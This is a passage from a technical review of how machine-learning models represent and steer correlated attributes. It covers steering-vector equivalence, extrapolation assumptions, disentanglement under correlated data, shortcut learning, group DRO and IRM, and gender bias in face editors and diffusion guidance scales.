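The vector v therefore has the same effect as v plus any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors would be equivalent.

The argument requires directions that don't influence the output, and these may not exist. A typical model has 2,000 to 8,000 activation dimensions and about 50,000 logits, so every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, where activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, and 200 activation vectors can't vary in more than 199 dimensions. They also acknowledge that a direction in which activations seldom vary may still affect the output. J changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference doesn't influence the output for any prompt. The proof assumes this condition without establishing it.

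The linear approximation also limits the result, because it omits effects that grow roughly with the square of the steering strength α. Doubling α doubles the part the proof covers but about quadruples the part it omits. The equivalence is therefore most secure for weak steering and becomes less so as steering pushes an attribute far beyond its usual range. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave the exact nonlinear case for future work. In their experiments, trait scores changed little at strengths up to 3.

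Those experiments added random directions at right angles to v, which may still influence the output. Classifiers scored the outputs for traits such as formality and politeness. Over ten random directions per trait, the additions shifted the scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. But adding a random direction as long as v moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as steering with v had. The additions changed the output in ways that a classifier for one trait barely detected, so they may well have caused off-target changes.

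Another of their comparisons is hard to interpret. They extracted a second vector for each trait by finding the direction in which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed about 123 degrees apart but produced similar sentiment scores. This could mean that the vectors produced the same effect in different ways, or that neither had much effect on sentiment.

A component with no influence on the output would matter to a researcher who wants to know how the model represents politeness, but not to a user who only wants polite answers. The user has a problem when two vectors raise politeness equally but differ in what else they change, because a test that scores only politeness cannot distinguish them.

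### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

Extrapolation requires an assumption linking seen attribute values to unseen ones. Without one, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Modulation Models*, a model's behaviour at an unseen value can change arbitrarily while its behaviour at every seen value stays the same. They study models in which the attributes set the probabilities of hidden "concepts", and the concepts generate the data.

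Their main positive result assumes an *affine* relationship, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum. If the attributes shift the relative log-probabilities of the concepts in this way, the data determine what happens at any setting that is a weighted sum of observed settings, with weights that add up to 1. Weights can be negative. For the four yes-or-no attributes,

1111 = 1000 + 0100 + 0010 + 0001 − 3 × 0000,

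and the weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and −3 do add up to 1. The five reference combinations therefore determine all 16, provided that no attributes interact. If pairs of attributes can interact but larger groups can't, it takes the 11 combinations with at most two attributes present. If every kind of interaction is possible, it takes all 16.

If the outcome is linear in a single numerical attribute, two observed values are enough to predict it at any other value. The outcome at 4, for example, is 4 times the outcome at 1 minus 3 times the outcome at 0. But errors grow with distance. If the estimates at 0 and 1 have independent errors of equal size, the error at 4 is √(4² + 3²) = 5 times as large. A slight curve, like the cubic term in the earlier example, also breaks the assumption of linearity. An analyst who knew that the curve was cubic could include a³ as a second quantity and observe a third value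 of a.

The theorem also has technical conditions, one of which is that every concept value must be possible under every attribute setting. If gender is the attribute and mustaches are among the concepts, CelebA fails this condition, because it has no women with mustaches.

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, ask when a model can recognise the part of an example that has not changed. They divide the factors that generate a picture into c, which stays within the training range, and s, which leaves it. The kind of animal could belong to c, and the camera angle or background to s. The label depends only on c.

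If s can alter every pixel, as a camera angle does, c must come from a finite list of possibilities and s must not move too far. The permitted distance is

D / (2J),

where D is the smallest gap between pictures of the correct class and pictures of any other, measured at the edge of the training range, and J is the fastest rate at which the picture changes. Within that distance the picture moves by less than half the gap, so it stays closer to its own class. Someone who has seen cats only from the front may recognise one from the side but not from behind. If s affects only a few pixels, and the remaining pixels identify c, then s can move any distance. A cow is still recognisable on the moon.

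Kong and colleagues tested both cases on artificial data with two classes, using 50 runs with one test example each. Their method was right 69% to 78% of the time across the distances they tried, compared with 36% to 59% for two existing methods. This is still well short of the perfect recognition that the theorems guarantee under ideal conditions. Editing is also harder than recognition, because the theorems can justify labelling a cow in an unfamiliar place but don't determine how a face should look with more of an attribute than any face in the data has.

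Pairs of examples can offer another way to separate correlated concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. The method subtracts one text's activations from the other's and describes each difference with as few changed concepts as possible.

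This preference for few changes settles the choice that the rotation left open. Suppose only language and gender vary, with a third of the pairs differing only in language, a third only in gender and a third in both. In the correct coordinates, an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 coordinates change per pair. In rotated coordinates that mix the two concepts, both coordinates nearly always change, so the average is about 2. The method therefore selects the correct coordinates. If language and gender changed together in every pair, both sets of coordinates would need two changes per pair, and the method could not distinguish between them.

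Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the separate directions, though not their names or lengths, under several conditions. The model must represent concepts linearly, and the varying concepts must have distinct directions that don't cancel one another out. For each concept, there must be pairs in which it stays fixed while the others change, though the others needn't all change in the same pair. The concepts can be correlated, but the last condition fails if they always change together, as in 0000 and 1111.

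They compared their method with ordinary *sparse autoencoders*, which describe each activation, instead of each difference, as a combination of a few learned features. On a small dataset with two correlated concepts, the new method's directions scored 0.90 for matching the true concepts, where 1 is perfect, and the ordinary autoencoders scored between 0.50 and 0.58. However, each pair in that dataset differed in only one concept, so the pairs already separated the concepts, even without labels. On a dataset about refusing requests, the new method scored 0.62, the ordinary autoencoders scored 0.57 to 0.61, and a simple classifier trained with labels scored 0.90.

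Joshi and colleagues suggest forming pairs by drawing any two prompts from a dataset. But the proof requires the unchanged concepts to be exactly equal within a pair, and two randomly chosen texts will seldom match exactly in something that varies by degree, such as formality. The guarantee is therefore more convincing for pairs in which someone has deliberately held most things fixed.

### Whether scale removes causal confusion

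A larger model trained on more data predicts that data better. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this also fixes *causal confusion*, in which a model treats a correlation as a cause.

The pessimistic case starts from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict a fixed body of text. Any correlation that helps with prediction lowers the training error, whatever produced it. In the earlier example, sunlight both raises vitamin D and damages skin. Suppose that among people with high vitamin D, 40% of outdoor workers and 10% of indoor workers have skin damage. In a town where 80% of the people with high vitamin D work outdoors, 34% of that group have damage. In a town where only 20% work outdoors, 16% do. If the records don't mention occupation, adding more of them from the first town only makes the 34% estimate more precise. Combining equal numbers from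 both towns gives 25%, which is wrong for each. None of these figures measures the effect of taking a vitamin D supplement.

The difference matters once people use the model to act or give advice. Acting well requires interventional probabilities, but static data provide conditional ones, as *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* notes.

Optimists reply that text is not purely observational, because it includes reports of randomised trials and laboratory experiments, as well as explanations of why correlation is not causation. To predict the results section of a drug trial, a model has to predict what happened when somebody intervened. People also learn most of their science from books rather than their own experiments. A model can learn both that vitamin D accompanies skin damage and that supplements don't cause it, because each fact helps to predict different passages.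 The impossibility results above don't rule this out, because they concern a learner that sees only examples and no reports of interventions.

Some optimists argue that a capable model might infer an unrecorded cause from context, for instance by guessing a patient's occupation from the rest of a medical note. They add that true causes may summarise a large dataset more compactly than many separate correlations do, in which case larger models would tend to find them. Pessimists answer that several hidden causes can fit the same data equally well, and that choosing between them requires labels or interventions. The claim about compactness is speculative, and training would still reward a model with the right causal account for using any correlation that improves its predictions.

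Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a reward for the result. This supplies interventions, but only on things the model's actions affect during training. More training on static data may just replace old correlations with new ones.

The optimists' reply is strongest for questions people have studied and written about, such as the effects of vitamin D. Far fewer texts report what happens to a piece of writing when its author becomes more polite and nothing else changes. The model's causal knowledge also doesn't correct an attribute direction computed from confounded examples. Even if White's encoder had given smiling and gender perfectly separate coordinates, the unbalanced difference of means would still have included some femaleness.

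## Experiments with correlations planted in the data

Experimenters can plant a correlation in training data to measure how much of a model's behaviour comes from confounding. They start with pictures or texts whose attributes they know, choose how often those attributes occur together in the training data, and then test the model on data where the correlation is absent or reversed. They compare its performance with that of a second model trained on data where the attributes are uncorrelated.

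A correlation coefficient doesn't fully describe what they planted. These two datasets both have a correlation of 0.58 between two yes-or-no attributes:

| Dataset | Both present | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 11% | 11% | 39% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) show in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* that models can extrapolate quite differently from two datasets with the same correlation when only one has overlap. In their example, a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", and has to name a green circle. Colour and shape predict the names equally well. If the learner also sees a purple diamond called a "fep", shape alone no longer explains the names, and people typically call the green circle a "dax". A learner that judges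 by overall similarity remains undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with a fep. In a simple version with points on a plane, neural networks fell between these two behaviours.

### Entangled coordinates

The rotation argument covered only independent attributes. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested what happens when attributes are correlated. They trained 4,260 encoder-decoder models on pictures of simple objects. They trained 2,880 of these models without labels, using six methods designed to give each attribute its own coordinate.

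In each dataset they tied one pair of attributes together, for example an object's size and the angle of view. With both attributes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²),

so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.2, a picture whose two values differ by 0.5 is about 23 times rarer than one whose values match. The table gives the average entanglement score, which measures how hard it is to separate the two attributes in the model's coordinates.

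| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Entanglement rose with the correlation in all three datasets, but the rise was large only for size and viewing angle. Scores for uncorrelated pairs in the same models hardly changed.

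Träuble and colleagues also prove why such models should entangle correlated attributes. The models generate data by varying their coordinates independently, so a model with one coordinate for size and another for viewing angle would generate large objects at every angle, including angles at which the data contain almost none. Under the proof's conditions, a model can match the distribution of the data only by mixing the attributes. If the attributes were independent, coordinates that separate them would fit the data as well as many that mix them, but when the attributes are correlated, the separate coordinates fit worse. In models trained on strongly correlated data, one coordinate typically changed size and angle together, along the planted correlation, and another changed them across it.

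With only 100 labelled pictures, a linear correction improved the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000, the score fell only a little further, to 0.15. The correction could fail for attributes without a natural order, such as colour. Training on pairs of pictures that differed in a single, unnamed attribute worked better and often separated the attributes perfectly, even though the pairs themselves followed the planted correlation.

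One of the models trained on the most strongly correlated data could also reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in that data. The encodings of these combinations continued the grid that the training pictures formed, but the model had no single coordinate for changing size alone. Its ability to represent the missing combinations is encouraging for anyone looking for an attribute direction, although pictures of a few computer-drawn objects are much simpler than faces or prose.

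### Why full labels can fail

Labelling every example with every attribute doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, explain why with a small calculation. Two attributes s₁ and s₂ have a correlation of 0.8. The model sees only noisy versions of them, x₁ and x₂, in which the noise has a tenth of the variance of the attribute. The most accurate linear estimate of the first attribute is then

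0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂.

The estimate uses x₂ because x₂ contains information about s₁ in these data. Without noise, x₁ would determine s₁ exactly and the weight on x₂ would be zero. The estimates explain 91.9% of the variance in the attributes on data like the training data, but 87.6% once the correlation is gone. The labels were correct throughout, but training on them taught the model to answer a conditional question whose best answer uses the correlation.

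A common remedy divides the model's encoding into one part per attribute and penalises the *mutual information* between the parts, which measures how well one part can be predicted from the other. But the attributes are correlated, so parts that share no information can't both describe their attributes fully. In the example, this penalty lowers the explained variance to 69.8% with the correlation and 65.0% without it.

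Funke and colleagues penalise *conditional mutual information* instead. With z₁ and z₂ as the two parts of the encoding, training minimises

prediction error + I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) + I(z₁; z₂ | s₂).

The first penalty, for example, penalizes any information z₁ carries about z₂ among examples with the same value of s₁. The encoding can then keep the association that comes from the attributes themselves, but the estimate of s₁ can't use x₂. In this example, the result explains 90.9% of the variance with or without the correlation, which on the original data is one percentage point less than without the penalty.

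A test on photographs used CelebA faces selected so that maleness and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. Most men in this training set smiled and most women didn't, whereas in CelebA as a whole women are somewhat more likely to smile than men. The table shows how often the models misclassified new faces.

| Training method | Unsmiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Unsmiling men (rare) |
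|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Labels and mutual information penalty | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Labels and conditional penalty | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

With all four groups weighted equally, the average error was 22.8% with labels alone, 22.3% with the ordinary penalty and 15.5% with the conditional one. The ordinary penalty mostly moved errors from the rare groups to the common ones. The conditional penalty reduced the total, but unsmiling men still had nearly three times the error rate of smiling men. The conditional penalty also requires the analyst to know which correlation to remove, and the implementation handles only categorical attributes.

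### A watermark on the dogs

*Shortcut learning* is the use of an accidental cue in place of the intended one. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a shortcut by adding a translucent watermark to 80% of 4,800 dog photographs and 20% of 4,800 cat photographs. In a balanced version of the data, half the photographs of each species had the watermark, and in a third version none did. They trained classifiers on each version and tested them on all three.

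Each score below is the percentage of random dog-and-cat pairs in which the classifier rates the dog as more likely than the cat to be a dog. This differs from accuracy, and guessing scores 50.

| Training data | Tested with the planted correlation | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
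| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

A classifier that used only the watermark would score 80 on the confounded data and 50 on the balanced data. The confounded classifiers had also learned about animals, since they scored 79.0 on the balanced data, but they lost 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative. They beat the other classifiers on the data they were trained for, so someone who tested them only on similar photographs would have chosen the most confounded model.

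Heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture a classifier uses would not have reliably revealed reliance on the watermark. Clark and colleagues tested five methods of making these maps, and all five highlighted the watermark even for classifiers that had never seen one in training. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been informative in training.

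### Which of two attributes a classifier learns

If all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a classifier can separate them by language or by type of text. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on such data, it classified by language, grouping Spanish prose with Spanish code and English code with English prose.

They repeated this test for 663 pairs drawn from 37 attributes of text, including formality, capital letters, lying and flattery. Besides fine-tuning the whole model, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They gave each attribute a single number, its *feature strength*, similar to a chess rating. The trained model or probe usually relied on the attribute with the higher number. Strengths estimated from the other pairs correctly predicted which attribute this would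 be in a new pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning.

For probes, a short calculation explains most of this. Let u be half the difference between the average activations of Spanish and English texts, and v half the difference between code and prose. Measured from the overall average, Spanish code lies at u + v and English prose at −(u + v), so the difference of means points along u + v. Spanish prose lies at u − v, and its score along that direction is

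(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|².

If u is longer than v, the score is positive and the probe groups Spanish prose with the Spanish code. In general, the probe classifies such mixed examples by whichever attribute moves the activations further. An attribute direction computed from the same data would also be u + v, and steering with it would add both attributes in full.

Activation differences predicted the results of fine-tuning less well. Naming the intended attribute in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it but barely affected the probes. Lying, flattery and references to being an AI were among the weakest attributes under both methods. A lie detector trained on lies that also differ from the true statements in style could therefore learn to detect style instead.

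Adding one of the two missing combinations, with labels that followed the weaker attribute, made the classifier handle the other missing combination correctly in 69% of pairs. This tended to fail when one attribute was much stronger than the other. A single strength score per attribute also fails to capture some effects. The fine-tuned model learned mood when trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when trained to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones. AI agents ran most of these experiments and people only spot-checked the code, so the overall pattern deserves more trust than any one result.

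Image classifiers also tend to rely on simple cues. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) planted correlations that held for 98% of each class. Accuracy on the worst group of test pictures was 1.8% when the confounding attribute was background brightness, 7.3% when it was the opacity of a watermark, and 38.2% when it was gender, which has no single simple visual sign. The classification tasks also differed, so the confounding attribute may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

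### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can be low even if a model fails on a rare combination of attributes. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups and minimises the error of the worst one:

minimise over θ the largest L_g(θ).

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined a group as a combination of a label and a confounding attribute. During training, their algorithm keeps raising the weight of groups in which the model's average error is high.

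One test, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A second test is to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. The third is to decide whether one sentence in MultiNLI contradicts another, and contradictions there often contain words such as "never".

| Accuracy in the worst group | Ordinary training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
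|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Much of the gain on the two image tests came from giving each group equal weight, which did not help on MultiNLI.

Group DRO worked well only when something stopped the network from memorising its training data. A large network can memorise the few blond men, which leaves almost no training error in any group for group DRO to reduce. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst CelebA group. A strong penalty on large weights raised group DRO to 86.7% but left ordinary training at 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

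### Predictors that hold across environments

Group DRO requires a label for the confounding attribute of every training example. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) requires only a label for the *environment* each example came from, such as a hospital or a country. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, but the link between cows and their shape should not. IRM aims to learn a representation of the data for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

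The practical version minimises

Σ R_e(Φ) + λ Σ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²,

where each sum runs over the environments. R_e is the error in environment e, Φ is the predictor's output, and w is a number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero if making the predictions slightly more or less confident wouldn't reduce the error. A predictor based on grass can't achieve that in both countries, because it ought to be more confident where the link is stronger. The number λ sets how much this counts against accuracy.

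"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its training method, IRM, mainly on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that identified every digit correctly and ignored colour would be 75% accurate. Colour matches the label for 80% of the digits in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a model that saw only grey digits.

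Group DRO would not solve this task if its groups were the two environments. A colour-based classifier is at least 80% accurate in both, while a shape-based one is only 75% accurate, so the colour-based classifier still has the better worst-case accuracy. Group DRO would need groups defined by label and colour, because a colour-based classifier is always wrong in some of those groups.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds a predictor valid in all environments, but their proof covers only linear models and requires many sufficiently different environments. By their formula, a linear representation that keeps 10 of 100 input dimensions needs more than 100 environments. They had no such proof for neural networks, though two environments were enough in the digit experiment.

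### Later comparisons

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, soon published a much less favourable comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the best published results. The table shows scores on the same benchmark, reported in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022).

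| Accuracy in unseen environments | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Average of six collections | 70.9% | 70.6% | 70.1% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three tests, each with a different environment left out of training, so they aren't directly comparable with the original 66.9%. But a model that identified digits perfectly would score 75% in all three tests, and no method came close to that.

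Choosing settings such as λ is part of the difficulty. Choosing them by accuracy on data that resemble the training data favours models that use colour, and choosing them by accuracy in the test environment requires information that researchers wouldn't have in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

These results are weaker evidence about group DRO as Sagawa and colleagues used it, because the benchmark's groups are whole environments. Most of its datasets also change how the images look without planting a misleading cue. Later work on that kind of task has mostly confirmed that ordinary training performs well. *ERM++* (2023) reports that additional tuning alone was enough to beat all recent methods on the benchmark. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026),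 IRM again scores lower than ordinary training on PACS (81.1% versus 83.8%), though some newer methods beat both, reaching up to 86.4%.

Delzer and Bender tested group DRO under harsher conditions. In most of their datasets, only eight of the 800 training pictures came from each rare group. Nearly every correction improved the average accuracy across groups, but methods that use explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better than group DRO. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent, ranking first in six of nine cases. It edits pictures to change the classifier's decision and asks an expert whether the true class has changed. Bender had helped develop this method, and in these tests the "expert" was a model trained on balanced data, an advantage group DRO did not have. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to classifiers that were already biased, whereas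 it normally guides training from the start.

The validation sets contained only two pictures from each rare group, so measured accuracy in a rare group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing between settings.

### What planted correlations leave out

Most remedies require knowing the confounding attribute, which an experimenter who plants a correlation already knows. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps of the classifier's decisions. For some datasets, they found usable clusters only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the confounding attribute could have found them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests a method that needs no group labels, but it runs the tests on Waterbirds, CelebA, Colored MNIST and similar datasets, whose hidden attributes researchers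 have known for years.

Natural data also contain many correlations at once. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that groups shrink quickly as confounding attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no label would divide a collection the size of Waterbirds into 2,048 groups, averaging about two pictures each. Most planted correlations are strong and involve a single pair of attributes. None of these benchmarks would reveal the combined effect of many weak correlations, such as the 64 in the earlier calculation. When the researchers working with Qwen correlated six attributes of text at once, the strengths measured in pairs no longer reliably predicted the outcome.

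Many of the models were small. Funke and colleagues used a three-layer network for their experiment with faces, and Delzer and Bender trained theirs from scratch. A large pretrained model has already learned correlations that the experimenter didn't plant or measure, and a model's size can change which attribute dominates. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning strengthened the safety-related attributes, harmfulness most of all.

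Except for the work of Träuble and colleagues, these experiments also test whether a model recognises an attribute, not whether it can generate a stronger version of it. For example, a dog classifier passes if it ignores the watermark.

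## Measurements of attribute directions in trained models

Researchers steer trained models to find out what else changes when one attribute is increased. They compute a direction for the attribute from labelled examples, either as the difference between the means of examples with and without it or as the perpendicular to the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. They then add the direction at several strengths, generate pictures or texts at each, and score the results for the target attribute and as many others as they can measure. The scores usually come from a classifier or another language model.

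Researchers didn't plant the correlations in these models' training data, so they don't know how much off-target change to expect. A change could come from those correlations or from the examples used to find the direction. It could also be damage from pushing the model along the direction, which may put the model in a state it never reached during training.

### Age, gender and glasses

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to PGGAN, a generator that turns 512 random numbers into a picture of a face. PGGAN was trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them with a classifier trained on CelebA's labels. For each attribute, they used the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces to find a boundary in the space of random numbers.

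| Pair of attributes | Correlation among generated faces | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Maleness and glasses | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Age and maleness | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Age and glasses | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Smiling and maleness | −0.08 | −0.10 |

The two columns nearly agree because the generator draws its 512 numbers independently from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. In such a space, the correlation between a face's positions along two directions equals the cosine between them. By the linear formula for off-target change, moving a face 3 units towards old age therefore also moves it 0.49 × 3, or about 1.5 units, towards maleness.

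*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the same work, found that the correlations between attributes in real CelebA-HQ photographs were very close to those in the generated faces. The generator seems to have learned the link between age, maleness and glasses from its training data. But the same classifier scored both sets, so any link it had learned from CelebA's labels would show up in both.

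Shen and colleagues subtracted 0.49 times the gender direction from the age direction to make a face older without making it more male. The resulting direction is at right angles to the gender direction, and adding the same amount of age requires moving about 15% farther along it than along the original age direction. In the examples they show, faces aged without changing gender. To add glasses without ageing the face or making it more male, they made two subtractions, one for age and one for gender. In one of these edits, the hair blended into the background.

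Subtraction did not work in the intermediate space of StyleGAN, a later generator, because the directions for age and glasses were already almost at right angles, which left nearly nothing to subtract. Making faces older still added glasses. When Shen and colleagues moved 2,000 faces along the age direction, the classifier's average score rose by 0.54 for age and by 0.20 for glasses. Positions in this space don't follow independent normal distributions, so a cosine near zero no longer implies a correlation near zero.

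The cosine between two attribute directions is also symmetric, but the off-target changes from editing along them need not be. In PGGAN, making a face older raised its glasses score by only 0.08, while adding glasses raised its age score considerably.

### Guidance and the share of women

Researchers can run a similar test on an image generator without computing a direction, by raising the guidance scale and counting who appears in the pictures. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, did this for gender and occupation. They define bias as the gap between a group's share of the pictures and a target share, and split it in two:

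total bias = (share at scale w − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share).

They call the first bracket *guidance bias* and the second *model bias*. Suppose the target is 50% women, and for some job a generator draws 40% women without guidance and 25% at w = 7.5. The model bias is then −10 percentage points and the guidance bias is −15. This split doesn't by itself identify a cause. It also depends on the reference scale, which is w = 1 (no guidance) for an ordinary generator and the scale used in retraining for one already retrained to be fair.

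Guidance at scale w multiplies a picture's probability by its score on the request raised to the power w. Kim and colleagues prove that the groups keep the same ratio at every scale if their scores have the same distribution. Equal averages are not enough. Suppose a generator, given no request, draws equal numbers of men and women. Every picture of a man scores 0.6, while half the pictures of women score 0.3 and half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.6, so they still appear equally often at w = 1. At w = 3, each group's share is proportional to the average of its cubed scores, which is 0.216 for men and 0.378 for women, so women make up 64% of the pictures. At w = 7.5, they make up 91%.

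The theorem covers the distribution that guidance is meant to produce. The sampler's actual output can differ, and the paper includes a proof for that output only in an idealised case with normal distributions.

They tested the condition most directly with an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier supplies the scores. They trained the classifier so that its scores had nearly the same distribution for men and women. Between w = 0 and w = 13, the share of women among smiling CelebA faces varied by 20.6 points with an ordinary classifier and 3.5 points with the matched one. For blond hair, which is much more strongly linked to gender, the figures were 39.2 and 12.4. Classifiers trained with reweighting or group DRO fell in between, at 11 to 12 points for smiling and 29 to 33 for blond hair. Those methods equalise a classifier's errors across groups, which doesn't make its score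 distributions match.

Most current generators compare estimates made with the request and with an empty prompt instead of using a separate classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore adjusted the empty prompt, moving its internal vector along an attribute direction, the line between "male" and "female", until the share of women was about the same at the lowest and highest scales.

Three generators produced faces of people in 33 occupations, at five guidance scales each. The table gives the largest distance from an even split at any of the five scales, averaged over the occupations. The maximum possible distance is 50 points.

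| Generator | Guidance scales | Ordinary guidance | Adjusted empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 | 1 to 5 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

In FLUX.2, the adjustment cut the average variation across scales by about half, from 15.9 to 8.4 points, with picture quality about the same. But it leaves the model bias in place, and a distance of 36 points still means that 86 of every 100 pictures show the same gender. The adjustment also requires a search for each prompt. A quicker version, which looks up the adjustment after generating ten pictures, reduced the variation for new prompts in Stable Diffusion 3 from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8.

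An image generator fine-tuned to be fair at one guidance scale can become unfair at others. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned at a guidance scale of w = 7.5 to draw men and women equally often, but its gender split still varied by 19.3 points between w = 2.5 and w = 12.5. Adjusting the empty prompt reduced this variation to 9.4 points. Fine-tuning at randomly chosen scales reduced it to 12.0 points, but raised the average distance from an even split from 14.1 to 16.5 points.

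Guidance increases a group's share if the group is more common under the request than under the empty prompt, whether or not it is the majority. In FLUX.2, occupations with about 63% women at the lowest scale kept that share as guidance increased, which suggests that the generator also draws about 63% women when the prompt is empty. For a job with 55% women without guidance, the odds of a woman would then be 1.22 under the request and 1.70 under the empty prompt. If scores were equal within each gender and the sampler were exact, each extra unit of w would multiply the odds by 1.22/1.70, or about 0.72. At w = 5, the share of women would have fallen from 55% to 24%.

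Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the empty prompt towards "male". The balance point moved from 63% to 50% in FLUX.2 and from 61% to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3. This is good evidence because they changed the suspected cause and the effect changed too. The explanation may also explain why guidance in FLUX.2 exaggerated the real majority in 96% of tests on mostly male jobs but in only 40% of tests on mostly female ones. In a test with four racial groups, the smallest group sometimes grew at the expense of the largest.

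### Sampler settings

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) also found in *How I Met Your Bias* that higher guidance scales strengthen correlations. When generators were trained on strongly correlated data, the correlation in their pictures was weaker than in the training data at low scales and with few denoising steps, and stronger at high scales. The same trained generator could therefore appear to reduce bias or to amplify it.

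Increasing the number of steps from 6 to 250 also raised the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. Picture quality levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising.

Roos and colleagues suggest that large steps introduce numerical errors early on, which push some pictures towards rarer outcomes before later steps clean them up. They did not test this explanation separately. In their experiments with coloured digits, adding fresh random noise during sampling also strengthened the correlation, but only at intermediate noise levels, perhaps because the sampler determines the background colour at that stage.

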